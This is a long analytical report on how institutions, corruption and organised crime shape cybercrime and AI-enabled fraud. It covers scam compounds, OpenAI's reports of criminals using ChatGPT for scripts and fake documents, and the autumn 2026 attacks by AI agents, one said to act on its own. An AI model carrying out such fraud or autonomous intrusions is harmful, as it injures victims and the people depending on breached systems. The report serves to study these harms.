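| Garg and Camp | Up to 119 countries | Governance had no clear effect once other factors were in the model |
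| Chen and colleagues | Regions within countries, worldwide | Technology went with more malicious addresses, good government with fewer |
| Srivastava and colleagues | 124 countries | Economic and technological resources mattered most |

Most of these results link cybercrime to a country's technology, but part of that link is an artefact, because criminals prefer fast, reliable computers and can hijack them in countries they have never visited. Chen and colleagues warn that the addresses in their data may show where good infrastructure is rather than where the criminals are.

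Kigerl found that richer countries sent more ordinary spam, while poorer countries sent more fraudulent email. Hijacked computers can send either kind, but fraud usually needs a person to answer victims who reply. Fraudulent email may therefore be a somewhat better guide than ordinary spam to where offenders live.

Garg and Camp combined four World Bank scores, for government effectiveness, regulation, the rule of law and control of corruption, into one measure of governance. Countries with better governance tended to have fewer infected computers (correlation −0.45), but when the model included income, internet access and other factors, the governance coefficient was indistinguishable from zero (0.0003, p = 0.76). Income lost its clear effect too, although the model explained over 40% of the differences between countries. Wealth, internet access and good government tend to go together, so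 the model can't separate their effects. Infected computers also usually belong to victims, so infection rates are a poor measure of where offenders live.

Chen and colleagues found a separate role for government. An improvement of one standard deviation in political conditions, measured with the World Bank's governance scores, was associated with 0.22 standard deviations fewer malicious addresses, while the same increase in technology was associated with 0.61 more. Better control of corruption was also associated with fewer malicious addresses, except in low-income regions. The exception would make sense if corruption matters only once a place has enough computers and connections for criminals to use.

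The choice of denominator can affect such findings. *Country Level IP Reputation*, from the American internet research centre CAIDA, compared countries' perceived corruption with the number of their internet addresses on a spam blocklist. The correlation was stronger for blocklisted addresses as a share of all a country's addresses than for blocklisted addresses per internet user.

These studies mostly test whether well-governed countries have less cybercrime, not whether good government weakens the effect of a new capability. Srivastava and colleagues tested something close to the second question. In their data, better technology was associated with more cybercrime, but the link was weaker in countries that had prepared better through laws, technical defences, training and co-operation.

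### Skills and the rule of law in Europe

In *A Crime 2.0*, Cho (2016) ran a similar test with digital skills and the rule of law, using 2010 data from up to 28 European countries. Cho measured skills by the share of people who had ever created a website, which ranged from 2% to 29%. For the rule of law, Cho used the World Bank's score, which then ran from about −2.5 to 2.5; Finland scored highest in the sample, at 1.98. The outcome was the share of city dwellers who had experienced any of six online harms in the past year, including viruses, phishing losses and card fraud.

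Skills had no clear effect in the simplest model. Cho then added an interaction term, which is one factor multiplied by another. It allows the effect of skills to depend on the rule of law. In the fullest version of the model, with 26 countries, the estimates were:

*ln(victims) = 0.08 × skills − 0.10 × rule of law − 0.04 × (skills × rule of law) + other factors*

Here *ln* is the natural logarithm. Collecting the terms that contain skills gives the effect of one extra percentage point of skilled people:

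*effect of skills = 0.08 − 0.04 × rule of law*

At a rule-of-law score of 0, each extra percentage point in the share of people with website skills goes with about 8% more victims. This association falls to zero at a score of 2. The table applies the formula to an invented case in which 40% of people are victims at first and that share rises by five points.

| Country with the same score as | Rule-of-law score | Effect of one point of skills | Victims after the rise |
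|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 0.38 | 0.065 | 55% |
| Greece | 0.61 | 0.056 | 53% |
| United Kingdom | 1.76 | 0.010 | 42% |
| Finland | 1.98 | 0.001 | 40% |

Cho measures the outcome as a logarithm, so the estimated effects are proportional. In these estimates, a stronger rule of law goes with a smaller percentage rise in victims, not just fewer extra victims.

These estimates are uncertain, though, because Cho estimated ten coefficients and a constant from only 26 countries. The published figures are also rounded, and that alone means the effect could vanish at any score between about 1.7 and 2.4. Finland is at the edge of the data, so it is safer to conclude that the effect fades as the rule of law improves than that it disappears in Finland.

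Because some hidden factor might raise both skills and cybercrime, Cho also used teenagers' reading scores to predict website skills. The estimates barely changed in the logarithmic model. This method works only if reading ability affects cybercrime solely through digital skills, which is doubtful because good readers may also be better at spotting a fake email.

A bigger problem is that Cho's theory is about offenders, while the data are about victims. Cho argues that offenders and victims are often in the same country, because scammers need the local language and local knowledge, and international gangs hire people who have them. This is reasonable for a phishing email in Finnish in 2010, but less so for a virus. One of the six harms also includes children visiting inappropriate websites, which may involve no offender. AI translation weakens the argument further, because a gang no longer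 needs a Finnish speaker to write the email.

The result may have another explanation. Countries where many people build websites probably do more of everything online, so there is more to attack. Where the law is strong, banks, regulators and police may protect people from the extra attacks. Institutions would then still reduce the harm from a new capability, but by protecting victims rather than by keeping programmers out of crime. Cho's data can't separate the two explanations.

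Digital skills are also an imperfect stand-in for AI. A country builds them up over years of schooling, and the people who have them must choose what work to do. Anyone with an internet connection can rent an AI model within minutes, including someone who could never have found work as a programmer. If AI replaces skill, it should help unskilled offenders most, and places with few programmers could become new centres. The existing centres should gain most if AI instead multiplies skill. Cho's estimates don't show which is more likely, though Cho notes that criminals could already buy ready-made toolkits in 2016, so the skill required had been falling before generative AI arrived.

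### Jobs, prosecution and foreign victims

Cho's explanation for why skilled people turn to crime starts with a 1968 model by the economist Gary Becker. A simple version is that crime pays when:

*criminal income − (chance of punishment × cost of punishment) > legal income*

Suppose a programmer could make $60,000 a year from ransomware, and a conviction would cost her the equivalent of $150,000. In a country with good jobs and competent police, she could earn $50,000 legally and would face a 20% chance of conviction. Her expected gain from crime is $60,000 − $30,000 = $30,000, so she takes the legal job. In a country where legal work pays $12,000 and the chance of conviction is 1%, her expected gain from crime is $58,500, nearly five times her legal income.

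This invented example also shows why it is hard to guess where AI will create new offenders. If AI raises criminal income by half, to $90,000, crime is worth $60,000 in the first country, which is more than the job. In the second country crime was already worth more than the job, so the programmer there earns more but her decision doesn't change. AI could therefore draw more people into crime in the better-governed country while helping criminals in the worse-governed one do more damage. It could also raise legal wages or eliminate programming jobs, which would change the comparison again.

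There is little evidence that a lack of jobs drives cybercrime. Chen and colleagues point to Nigeria's "Yahoo Boys", online fraudsters who are mostly well-educated undergraduates, and blame unemployment, weak cybercrime laws and corruption. Cho found no clear effect of graduate unemployment in the main model. In another version, unemployment went with more cybercrime only where more than about 11% of people had made a website. This fits the theory that skilled people with few job prospects turn to cybercrime, but the result weakened when Cho added further interactions. In the University of Oxford's *World-first 'Cybercrime Index' ranks countries by cybercrime threat level*, Miranda Bruce says the team can now test this theory against its data.

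The chance of punishment depends on whether the police want to catch cybercriminals, as well as whether they can. A ransomware group that targets foreigners brings money into the local economy, and its victims don't vote there or complain to the local police. Garg and Camp argue that cybercrime can leave the offenders' own area better off, at least in the short term, which gives local police less reason to crack down. Even an honest police chief with a small budget might reasonably put local burglaries first, and a corrupt one might ask for a share of the ransom money.

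This kind of toleration often comes with an unwritten condition that offenders leave their own country alone. Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spam and malware, says the mainly Russian criminals behind early botnets (networks of hijacked computers) attacked other countries but spared Russians. That restraint later broke down, and Spamhaus counted almost 600,000 infected computers in Russia. The early pattern is hard to explain by weak law enforcement alone, because criminals who didn't fear the police would have had little reason to spare Russians. Patriotism may have played a part, but so may the expectation that Russian police would act if Russians complained.

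Bruce and colleagues acknowledge that in some high-ranking countries, corrupt officials may protect criminals, or local police may implicitly approve of them. Chen and colleagues note that corrupt staff at an internet provider can also help criminals by making it easier to register fake websites.

This helps explain how Russia can be capable and still rank first, but it doesn't explain the United States, which has well-paid programming jobs and active prosecutors. The country's size probably accounts for some of its score. Foreigners' use of American computers and bank accounts may also raise it, although the survey asked where offenders are based.

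### New places or existing centres?

The World Cybercrime Index can't show how AI has affected cybercrime, because the experts it surveyed answered in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. But its results hint that crimes requiring less skill come from more countries. The experts named 41 countries as significant sources of technical products and 43 for attacks and extortion, compared with 49 for scams and 63 for cashing out, which Bruce and colleagues consider the least technical of the five types of cybercrime in the index. If AI makes technical crimes easier, they might spread to more countries too.

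The most relevant recent evidence is an August 2026 report by INTERPOL, the international police organisation, based on information from 36 African countries. According to Xinhua's *South Africa emerges as Africa's prime cybercrime target as AI fuels attacks* (2026), 72% of the countries surveyed reported scam centres, and financial losses from cybercrime rose from $192 million to $484 million after 2024. *AI Now Drives 55% of Cybercrime in Africa, INTERPOL Finds* (Diarra, 2026) reports that INTERPOL linked AI to 55% of recorded cases.

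These figures don't show how much of the growth AI caused. A fraudster who uses a chatbot to correct one email might have committed the same fraud without it. Better recording may also explain some of the rise in losses.

The locations of scam centres are more informative, and they weakly suggest that cybercrime remains concentrated where it was already established. INTERPOL found the highest concentration of scam centres in Southern and West Africa, which include Nigeria, Ghana and South Africa, the three African countries in the index's top 15 in 2021. But a report of a scam centre in 2026 doesn't show when it opened, and the 72% figure covers much of the continent. AI may be both making established groups more productive and helping newcomers elsewhere to copy them.

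Repeating the 2021 survey would give a better answer. If AI is spreading cybercrime, experts should name more countries for technical products and extortion, and the ratings for technical skill in places like Ghana should move closer to Russia's. If AI is strengthening the old centres, Russia, Ukraine and China should receive a larger share of the nominations. The war in Ukraine would complicate the comparison because it has disrupted both Russia and Ukraine.

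## How do corruption and organised crime turn AI tools into large-scale fraud?

One person with a phone can commit online fraud, but criminal gangs also run it from scam compounds, guarded sites where workers, many of them trafficked, defraud people online. One compound, KK Park, covered 210 hectares in Myawaddy, a town in Myanmar near the Thai border, and held about 30,000 people in November 2024. According to *A World of Deceit* (Amerhauser and Goodwin, 2026), six companies each managed one zone of KK Park, and criminal gangs rented or bought space inside the zones.

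Amerhauser and Goodwin wrote their study for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC), a research network based in Geneva. They conclude from interviews and case studies on several continents that scam centres do best where corruption goes beyond small bribes to high-level political protection. Large centres need this protection because a site with 30,000 people cannot be hidden, while a fraudster working alone at home may need none.

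### What a compound needs

A compound needs land, protection, workers, internet access, victims and a way to launder money. Corruption and AI mostly supply different things.

| Need | What corruption or armed protection supplies | What AI supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Permission to operate, often in casinos or special economic zones | Nothing |
| Protection | Police or armed groups that guard the site or leave it alone | Nothing |
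| Workers | Freedom to hold people by force | Job adverts, translation between staff, some of the writing |
| Internet access | Little; some gangs use smuggled satellite equipment | Nothing |
| Victims | Little | Scripts, translation, false identities, forged documents |
| Laundering | Weak supervision of exchanges, casinos and banks | Little, on present evidence |

Corrupt officials can protect a fraud gang from police raids, and chatbots can write to victims in their own languages, so a gang with both can defraud more people than a gang with only one. The main need that both can help meet is labour, so AI could change the business most there.

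Scam compounds are protected in different ways across the region. The criminologist Hai Thanh Luong contrasts parts of Myanmar, where the rule of law has collapsed, with Cambodia and Laos, where governance is weak and corrupt. Myawaddy, in Myanmar, is still under the control of the Border Guard Force, which is formally part of the country's army and largely runs the local economy. The EU, Britain and the United States have sanctioned its leader, Saw Chit Thu. In Laos, police have reportedly helped guard the Golden Triangle Special Economic Zone, where much of the country's scam industry was based. Across the region, business and political elites help decide where compounds may open and influence how police treat them. Researchers have identified more than 200 compounds in Cambodia alone.

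More state capacity would therefore not always help. A stronger government in Myanmar might retake Myawaddy, but a better-equipped police force elsewhere could guard the compounds more effectively if the compounds' patrons still influenced it.

Amerhauser and Goodwin also report that officials in Cambodia, Myanmar and Ukraine have acted as "licensors", letting well-connected scam centres operate and closing others. So a raid is weak evidence that a government has turned against the industry, because the gang running the centre may just have lost the official who protected it.

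Protection also lets managers use violence and debt to keep workers from leaving. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) has identified people from at least 80 countries and territories in the region's compounds, according to *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy* (Koroleva, 2026).

Laundering depends less on the host country. Lucente cites an analysis that attributes most illicit cryptocurrency transactions in 2025 to stablecoins, which are designed to hold a steady value. Criminals often move them through wallets that no regulated company controls. Compound owners often run exchange services themselves, and hundreds of such services operate across Southeast Asia, Hong Kong and Taiwan.

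### AI inside the compounds

Much of the direct evidence on how scam compounds use AI comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which reports on criminal groups whose accounts it has closed. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network that was probably in or near Poipet, a Cambodian city with many reported compounds. Its members used ChatGPT to invent lovers and investment experts, translate messages to victims, and make images of fake passports and legal notices.

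They also used it to record workers' debts and fines, translate messages between staff, and make adverts for "chatter" jobs that promised flights, meals and visas. Some conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts. So AI was helping managers recruit and control workers, as well as doing some of the workers' writing. A manager whose staff come from many countries needs interpreters, and a chatbot can do that work cheaply. AI may therefore make trafficking easier for as long as the gangs still want workers.

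Fraud gangs still seem to want people with language skills. Koroleva reports that adverts linked to the industry have sought speakers of German, Polish, Dutch, Spanish, Italian, French, Swedish, Norwegian and English, all of which chatbots write well. Gangs may want people for phone and video calls, or they may be entering new markets so fast that they need both people and software.

Gangs may also keep their workers because forced labour is so profitable. Lucente cites estimates from the UN human rights office that scam operations in the Mekong region, which includes Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, take in more than $43.8 billion a year and have at least 300,000 workers. That is about $146,000 per worker, far more than it costs to feed and guard someone. At that rate, a gang gains more by using AI to increase each worker's takings than to cut staff.

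Most recorded uses are simple. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) covers networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Most of them added AI to scams they already ran, mainly to translate and to write messages and social media posts. One Cambodian group also had ChatGPT continue conversations with targets while posing as an investment expert. KERO, a Californian television station, reported that OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo called the pattern "evolution, not revolution", but that he added that evolution happens quickly in AI.

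OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a more automated case, a fake dating agency in Cambodia that targeted young Indonesian men. The gang used ChatGPT itself and also ran an automated chatbot, a combination OpenAI considered unusual. INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) warns that AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps with little human direction, can plan and run a whole fraud campaign. That warning doesn't show how many gangs use them.

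OpenAI's reports can't show this either. They are good evidence of how some compounds use AI but poor evidence of how many do, because OpenAI sees only its own users and chooses which cases to publish. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that more of the groups OpenAI bans appear to use several companies' models. A gang that runs an open-weight model on its own computers leaves no record with any developer.

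OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as criminals use it to carry them out. This ratio doesn't measure how much money is saved or lost. One successful scam may cost thousands of dollars, while many of the people who check a message would have ignored it anyway.

### Counted cases and estimates

The figures for the industry's size range from police case files to worldwide guesses.

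| Figure | What it covers | Type | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.1 billion | Assets lost in more than 1,500 cross-border fraud cases since 2024 | Cases counted by INTERPOL | INTERPOL |
| 651 arrests | One operation against online scams in 16 African countries | Counted | Lucente |
| $64 billion | Yearly revenue of cyber-scam operations worldwide | Estimated | Lucente |
| $88.3–114.1 billion | Scam losses in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand, 2025 | Estimated | Koroleva |
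| $442 billion | Losses to financial fraud worldwide, 2025 | Estimated | INTERPOL |

INTERPOL's own cases add up to about 0.25% of the $442 billion estimated by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance. A large gap is expected because most frauds never reach INTERPOL, but it means that INTERPOL's records provide almost no check on the estimate.

Estimates also change meaning as people repeat them. Lucente first says 300,000 people work in the Mekong's scam industry, many of them trafficked, but later says 300,000 were trafficked and forced to work there. GI-TOC's press release *New report shows how scam centres have become a global phenomenon* (2026) attributes $1 trillion a year in thefts to scam centres, but the study it announces gives that figure for all scams and fraud. The UN human rights office's figure for scam operations is about a sixteenth as large.

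Comparisons over time have similar problems. UNODC (2024) put losses in East and Southeast Asia at between $18 billion and $37 billion in 2023. Its estimate for 2025 is at least about three times as high, but it also covers Australia and New Zealand, so the two estimates can't be used to calculate a growth rate. Police forces sent 54% more fraud-related alerts and requests through INTERPOL in 2025 than in 2024. INTERPOL presents that as a sign of better co-operation between police forces, so the increase may show little about the amount of fraud.

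None of these totals separates fraud that used AI from other fraud. INTERPOL (2026) announced that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as traditional fraud. Even if the ratio is right, AI may not have caused the whole difference, because richer and better-organised gangs probably adopted it first.

### Crackdowns and relocation

Many of the China-linked gangs that run scam compounds in Southeast Asia moved there after crackdowns in China. In 2024 the Philippines banned the offshore gambling companies that scam centres had used as a front, and similar companies have since appeared in Sri Lanka. By January 2026, the KK Park compound in Myanmar was almost entirely rubble, but observers found new compounds deeper inside the country, and some experts said the crackdown was largely for show.

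The arrest of Chen Zhi in January 2026 was a bigger blow. Chen led the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate that had business interests in more than 30 countries and was already under American and British sanctions. Some Cambodian compounds closed after his arrest, but many others kept recruiting or moved abroad. Messages on Telegram suggest that Cambodian gangs are also moving into ordinary homes and offices. In Laos, small compounds have appeared in the capital, Vientiane, and in Khammouane Province, far from the Golden Triangle zone.

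Lucente reports that such displacement is typical, but not every new scam centre is a relocated one. NYSEAN's *Transnational Crime Steals Billions in Southeast Asia* reports that Benedikt Hofmann, a UNODC official, attributed the spread partly to the industry's natural growth and partly to hedging against future crackdowns. Some centres in Africa or the Pacific would have opened even without action against KK Park. INTERPOL (2025) found that 74% of trafficking victims in its scam-centre notices from the previous five years had gone to Southeast Asia, so the industry was still concentrated there as it spread.

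Displacing gangs can also reduce harm. If police close a compound with 10,000 workers and the gangs reopen elsewhere with 6,000, they have lost 40% of their workforce. They may also have lost equipment and expensive political connections. Arrest totals don't show whether the workforce shrank, because they leave out the people who went back to work.

A country that acts alone can close a site, but the organisers, customer lists and money may all be abroad. It may also not want to act if few of the victims live there. Turkish gangs reportedly avoid Turkish victims, and some networks in Eastern Europe and the Caucasus forbid branches to defraud people in the country where they operate. Pressure from abroad can partly make up for the lack of local complaints. Amerhauser and Goodwin attribute some recent enforcement to sanctions and travel bans by the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan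 and others. These measures can threaten a patron whom the local police would never arrest, although compounds may reopen once attention moves elsewhere.

### Small groups in Nigeria and South Africa

Nigerian fraud groups operate with less protection, many of them from rented houses or flats known as "Hustle Kingdoms". A "chairman" pays the rent, feeds the workers and chooses the type of fraud, usually in return for 70% of the takings. Workers keep the other 30%, or 40% in some houses. Other houses are more like co-operatives, whose members share the rent. The workers join by choice, whereas many in the compounds can't leave.

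Corruption still helps, but it costs less because a house with a few laptops seldom needs a minister's protection. Nigerian fraudsters reportedly bribe local police to avoid arrest or get out of custody, and some pay the authorities a small regular percentage. In December 2024, Nigeria's anti-fraud agency arrested 792 people in a seven-storey building in Lagos, including 148 Chinese and 40 Filipinos. That operation was closer to the Asian model, and any protection the organisers had was not enough for a site of that size.

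Nigerian confraternities, secretive brotherhoods with members in many countries, have made their operations in South Africa even smaller. Amerhauser and Goodwin describe cells of up to about six people who share scripts, technical help and false identities with other cells. The cells reportedly make up for their size with technical skill, including the use of AI deepfakes. Many rent luxury homes in gated estates, where private guards and cameras slow down police raids. This protection comes legally with the rent, but some fraudsters also use their influence with security staff to see camera footage and spot undercover police.

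This is the best evidence that AI could let fraudsters operate without corrupt officials, but it is limited. It comes from interviews, and the cells depend on a large organisation that trains members and moves money. The confraternities were in South Africa long before generative AI, the largest since at least the early 2000s, so AI may have made an existing fraud operation more productive rather than created it.

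In a hypothetical example, a protected compound has 1,000 workers, an unprotected cell has six, and each worker brings in $100,000 a year. AI then lets each worker handle five times as many victims.

- The compound's takings rise from $100 million to $500 million.
- The cell's takings rise from $600,000 to $3 million.

Both grow fivefold, but AI adds $400 million in the compound and only $2.4 million in the cell. Corruption therefore increases the extra money AI brings in without changing the fivefold ratio. The example assumes gangs can find five times as many victims. That may be realistic for now, since Amerhauser and Goodwin found little friction between rival gangs except over payment channels and money laundering.

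AI could raise a small cell's takings by a larger proportion than a compound's, though. A compound may already employ translators, designers and scriptwriters. Six people in a house can't cover all those jobs, so AI may give them skills they never had. But even if the cell's takings rose tenfold and the compound's only fivefold, the compound would still gain far more money.

The compound could also use AI to shrink. If each worker were five times as productive, it could earn the same $100 million as before with 200 people, who would fit on a few office floors. It has little reason to do this while protection is cheap. A crackdown makes large compounds more expensive to run, so it may push gangs to use AI and move to smaller sites that police are less likely to notice.

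Corruption can also support large-scale fraud without AI. In Colombian prisons, guards reportedly run scam groups in which prisoners make the calls. In one account, the organiser takes half the money and the caller 10%. Amerhauser and Goodwin found no evidence that these groups use AI, yet some ringleaders handle between $250,000 and $500,000 a year.

### The Global Organized Crime Index

The case studies come from places researchers already knew to be centres of fraud, so testing whether the pattern holds more widely requires data on countries without well-known fraud compounds. GI-TOC's *Global Organized Crime Index 2025* (2025) covers all 193 UN member states. Experts score 15 criminal markets and five types of criminal actor from 1 to 10, with higher scores meaning more crime. They separately score 12 kinds of resilience, such as courts, police, prevention and controls on money laundering,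 with higher scores meaning stronger defences.

Financial crime is the most widespread criminal market, with an average score of 6.21. State-embedded officials have the highest average score among criminal actors, at 6.04, and their influence is severe in 80 countries, according to GI-TOC's *Gap between criminality and resilience is widening* (2025).

State-embedded actors are much weaker where resilience is high (correlation −0.803). GI-TOC also compared changes over time in countries where resilience improved with changes in countries where it didn't (a method called difference-in-differences). Assuming both groups would otherwise have followed the same path, it found that a one-point rise in resilience went with a 1.80-point fall in the influence of state-embedded actors.

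That figure is probably too high to use as a forecast. GI-TOC found statistically significant effects for eight of the 12 kinds of resilience, ranging from 0.17 to 0.28 points, and these eight add up to exactly 1.80. If GI-TOC estimated them separately and then added them, the total counts some improvements more than once, because a country that reforms its courts often tightens its money-laundering controls too. The scores also overlap, because an expert's view of whether ministers protect smugglers will probably affect the ratings for both state-embedded actors and political leadership.

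The effect on crime itself is much smaller. In GI-TOC's preliminary estimate, a one-point fall in the score for state-embedded actors goes with a 0.14-point fall in the average score for criminal markets. The largest rise in average resilience GI-TOC recorded in any country was 0.58 points. By its estimates, a rise that large would reduce the score for state-embedded actors by about one point and the score for criminal markets by about 0.15 points, on a ten-point scale.

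The link with fraud is weaker still. The correlation between resilience and financial crime is −0.24, so resilience accounts for about 6% of the differences in financial crime between countries. Cyber-dependent crime, which includes hacking and ransomware, is more common where resilience is higher (a correlation of +0.32). Mark Shaw, GI-TOC's director, writes in the Index that these kinds of crime depend less on violence or corruption than traditional organised crime does. His description fits the small cells in South Africa better than KK Park.

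However, the weak correlations don't show that institutions have little effect on fraud. A country can score high for cybercrime in the Index because offenders work there or because victims live there. Denmark scores 8.21 for resilience but also 6.50 for cyber-dependent crime, and GI-TOC attributes the crime score to criminals frequently targeting the country. The Index's financial crime score also covers tax evasion and embezzlement, so a country can score badly without having any online scammers.

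GI-TOC attributes the recent rise in financial and cyber-dependent crime to digital change, "particularly the growing adoption of artificial intelligence". The Index does not measure AI use, so its scores can't confirm this. The score for financial crime rose more than that of any other market, from 5.98 in the 2023 edition to 6.21. It rose in 78 countries, stayed the same in 104 and fell in 11. This uneven pattern could mean that AI increases fraud only where conditions allow it, but it could also have many local causes unrelated to AI.

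The cybercrime score gives the claim less support. It rose from 4.55 to 4.65, about as much as the score for people smuggling, which rose from 5.16 to 5.25, and less than the score for synthetic drugs. If AI were the main cause of the rise, the cybercrime score should have risen clearly more than the smuggling score. Fraud may have increased more than smuggling, but the Index has no separate score for it.

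## Do AI-enabled cyberattacks do more damage where institutions are weaker?

The Global Organized Crime Index does not distinguish between countries where hackers work and countries where they find victims. The cyberattacks of autumn 2026 allow a more direct comparison, because attackers used a handful of AI tools against rich and poor countries within weeks of each other. These attacks are a partial natural experiment, an event that researchers did not arrange but can analyse somewhat like a trial. The experiment is only partial because a trial assigns treatments at random, while these attackers chose their targets for reasons such as access to diplomatic secrets.

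### The attacks of autumn 2026

The largest documented campaign began on 17 October. *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign*, by the American security company CrowdStrike, attributes it to Vapor Panda, the company's name for an espionage group linked to China. The group directed AI agents through a framework called ARTEX, which ran mostly on the Chinese model DeepSeek. In 11 days, the group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, according to *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026). CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers were active inside nine of those organisations.

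Some of the worst intrusions were in middle-income regions. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports extensive intrusions at two Latin American foreign ministries, a probable one at a third, and another at an interior ministry in the Middle East. But the attackers also read mailboxes at a government body in Greece, an EU member, which had apparently not replaced a set of security keys since 2022. All of these claims come from CrowdStrike, and Bot Mutiny found no confirmation from a government or a victim.

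CrowdStrike recovered material from the attackers' own server, which they had left partly exposed, so its knowledge of the targets depends less than usual on victims noticing and reporting an attack. A breakdown of targets and intrusions by country could therefore show whether attackers succeeded more often where institutions were weaker.

Nine intrusions would still be too few for a firm answer. If half the potential targets were in well-governed countries and half in badly governed ones, and institutions made no difference, the nine would split 6–3 or more unevenly about half the time. Only a split of 8–1 or 9–0 would be good evidence, because chance would produce a split that uneven about 4% of the time.

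In November, Switzerland's cybersecurity agency confirmed the country's first five attacks by AI agents, four of which had succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Three of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure, a category that includes electricity and water suppliers, and two of those three succeeded.

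Switzerland's 80% and CrowdStrike's 5% or less should not be compared directly. CrowdStrike's denominator includes organisations that attackers tried and failed to enter, while the Swiss figure covers cases that victims reported, and a company that repels an attack may never notice it. The Swiss figure is also based on only five cases, which are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to over 99%.

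Even so, the Swiss cases show that a rich country with little corruption can't count on keeping AI agents out. More encouragingly, the agency knew of no major disruption, and small and medium-sized companies had come forward voluntarily within days, which may reflect trust in the authorities.

Other rich countries faced similar attacks. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* describes a campaign that stole data from financial institutions. Italy's incident response team saw AI agents break into many systems within hours. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, some of which knocked services offline.

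The security company Kaspersky described a smaller campaign against educational institutions in several African and Latin American countries. As Zorz recounts, the attackers broke in manually and then did nothing for two weeks. After installing an AI agent, they took control of the network's main administrator accounts within three to four days and copied a database.

AI-enabled attacks can succeed even against skilled organisations in countries with capable governments. In September, an attacker took full control of a system at the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure in 12 minutes, according to the institute's account, as relayed by Bot Mutiny. The institute, whose work is finding security flaws, attributed the attack to an AI agent acting on its own. Weak capacity may matter more when attackers stay quiet for two weeks, because a well-staffed security team would then have a chance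 to find them.

The autumn attacks therefore provide little evidence that good institutions keep AI agents out. They do not show whether such institutions limit the damage once an attacker is inside, by shortening the interruption or keeping essential services running without the affected system.

### Was AI behind Ghana's bank failures?

On Friday 27 November, banking apps and USSD services failed across Ghana, and many customers could not reach their money. USSD services are text menus that let people bank on a basic phone without internet access. *Bank of Ghana imposes transaction limits after cyber attacks* (2026), from the Ghanaian newspaper the New Statesman, names GCB Bank, Fidelity Bank and Stanbic Bank among those affected.

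Two days later, Ghana's central bank, the Bank of Ghana, confirmed cyberattacks on several sectors of the economy in its press release *Recent Cyber Attacks and Service Disruptions*. The bank capped daily withdrawals from bank accounts and mobile-money wallets, set daily and monthly limits for mobile-money agents, and told banks to stay open longer. Customers who needed more than the limit had to go to a branch and prove who they were, according to Graphic Online's *Bank of Ghana confirms cyberattack on banks; temporarily limits daily digital withdrawals*.

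The Bank of Ghana soon blamed AI for the banking disruptions. GhanaWeb's *BoG uncovers 'sophisticated' cyber-attack behind banking disruptions* (2026) reports that the bank identified "agent swarm" attacks, in which several AI agents divide up an intrusion and share what they learn. The New Statesman's *Bank of Ghana warns of AI agent swarm cyberattacks on banking services* (2026) adds that the governor expanded a shared security command centre and ordered banks to install smarter fraud monitoring.

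The public evidence for AI's role is thin. Both newspapers describe how agent swarms work in general but cite no trace of one at a Ghanaian bank. GCB and Stanbic told customers they were carrying out maintenance, and Fidelity blamed a technical problem. Banks have reason to play down an attack, but a central bank also has reason to describe the attacker as formidable after the payment system falters.

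The number of attempted attacks doesn't settle the question either. The New Statesman's *Bank of Ghana prioritizes containing AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Elhanan Owureku Asare, the central bank's head of fintech, said some institutions had counted over 200,000 attempts to enter their systems in about a day. The attack on the Dutch institute alone produced more than 450,000 requests, so a single attack could account for all 200,000. Ordinary automated scanning, which is much older than AI agents, can also produce large counts.

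AI probably played some part, given that similar attacks happened elsewhere that month and the central bank had access to the banks' own records. But nobody has shown publicly that it did, or that the attackers, rather than the banks' precautions, took the apps offline.

The response is easier to judge, and it showed that the state had some capacity to act. A cap limits how much a thief can take from each account before anyone notices, which reduces the loss from each successful theft. It also inconveniences honest customers. A shopkeeper who normally pays her supplier by phone may have to close the shop and queue at a branch, and figures for stolen money don't include the time she loses.

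The central bank reported no sign that customers' deposits had been compromised, and Asare said that financial institutions must bear any losses. Many banks in poorer countries could afford to. The New Statesman's *World Bank reports high cyber risks in emerging economies* (2026) gives World Bank figures for 1,415 banks in emerging and developing economies. Their median capital (roughly, the owners' money that absorbs losses) was 18.2% of risk-weighted assets in 2024. Capital can cover stolen money, but it can't restore a banking app that has gone down.

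### Denmark's spare bank

To prepare for a long outage, Denmark's central bank has started to build a Dormant Emergency Bank, which would take over if an attack paralysed a major bank or the country's banking infrastructure. People could still receive salaries, use cards and transfer money. O'Dwyer (2026), in *Denmark Readies Emergency Reserve Bank to Fight Cyberattacks*, also describes a simpler scheme that lets shops accept cards offline for up to seven days. The terminal stores each payment and settles it later. The central bank expected the scheme to be fully running at grocery chains and pharmacies by the end of 2026.

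Ghana relied on cash machines, branch counters and mobile-money agents. This fallback is cheaper than a backup bank, but it needs staff, cash and customers who can travel to a branch. It may work fairly well in a country where many people still use cash. Danes need a backup bank more because they now pay for so much by card and phone.

The comparison doesn't show that rich countries in general are ready for a payments outage. Tronco (2026), in *Central banks call a 24-hour payments outage a 'critical or significant' threat*, reports that 92% of 25 central banks surveyed described offline payments as unavailable or available only in limited or proprietary forms. More than 70% said a 24-hour failure at their largest payment provider would be a critical or significant threat to financial stability. Federal Reserve staff found no fully offline digital payment system operating in the United States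 as of August 2024. Denmark is unusual even among rich countries, and no large attack has yet tested its plans.

### A shortage of people to call

An organisation that can't repair its own systems usually hires an incident response firm to find and remove the intruders and restore the network. In October 2026 those firms ran short of staff. On 29 October the Israeli firm Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had in the first six months of the year, its chief executive told Reuters. The calls that day came from an Asian client, an American company, a cryptocurrency firm and several European companies.

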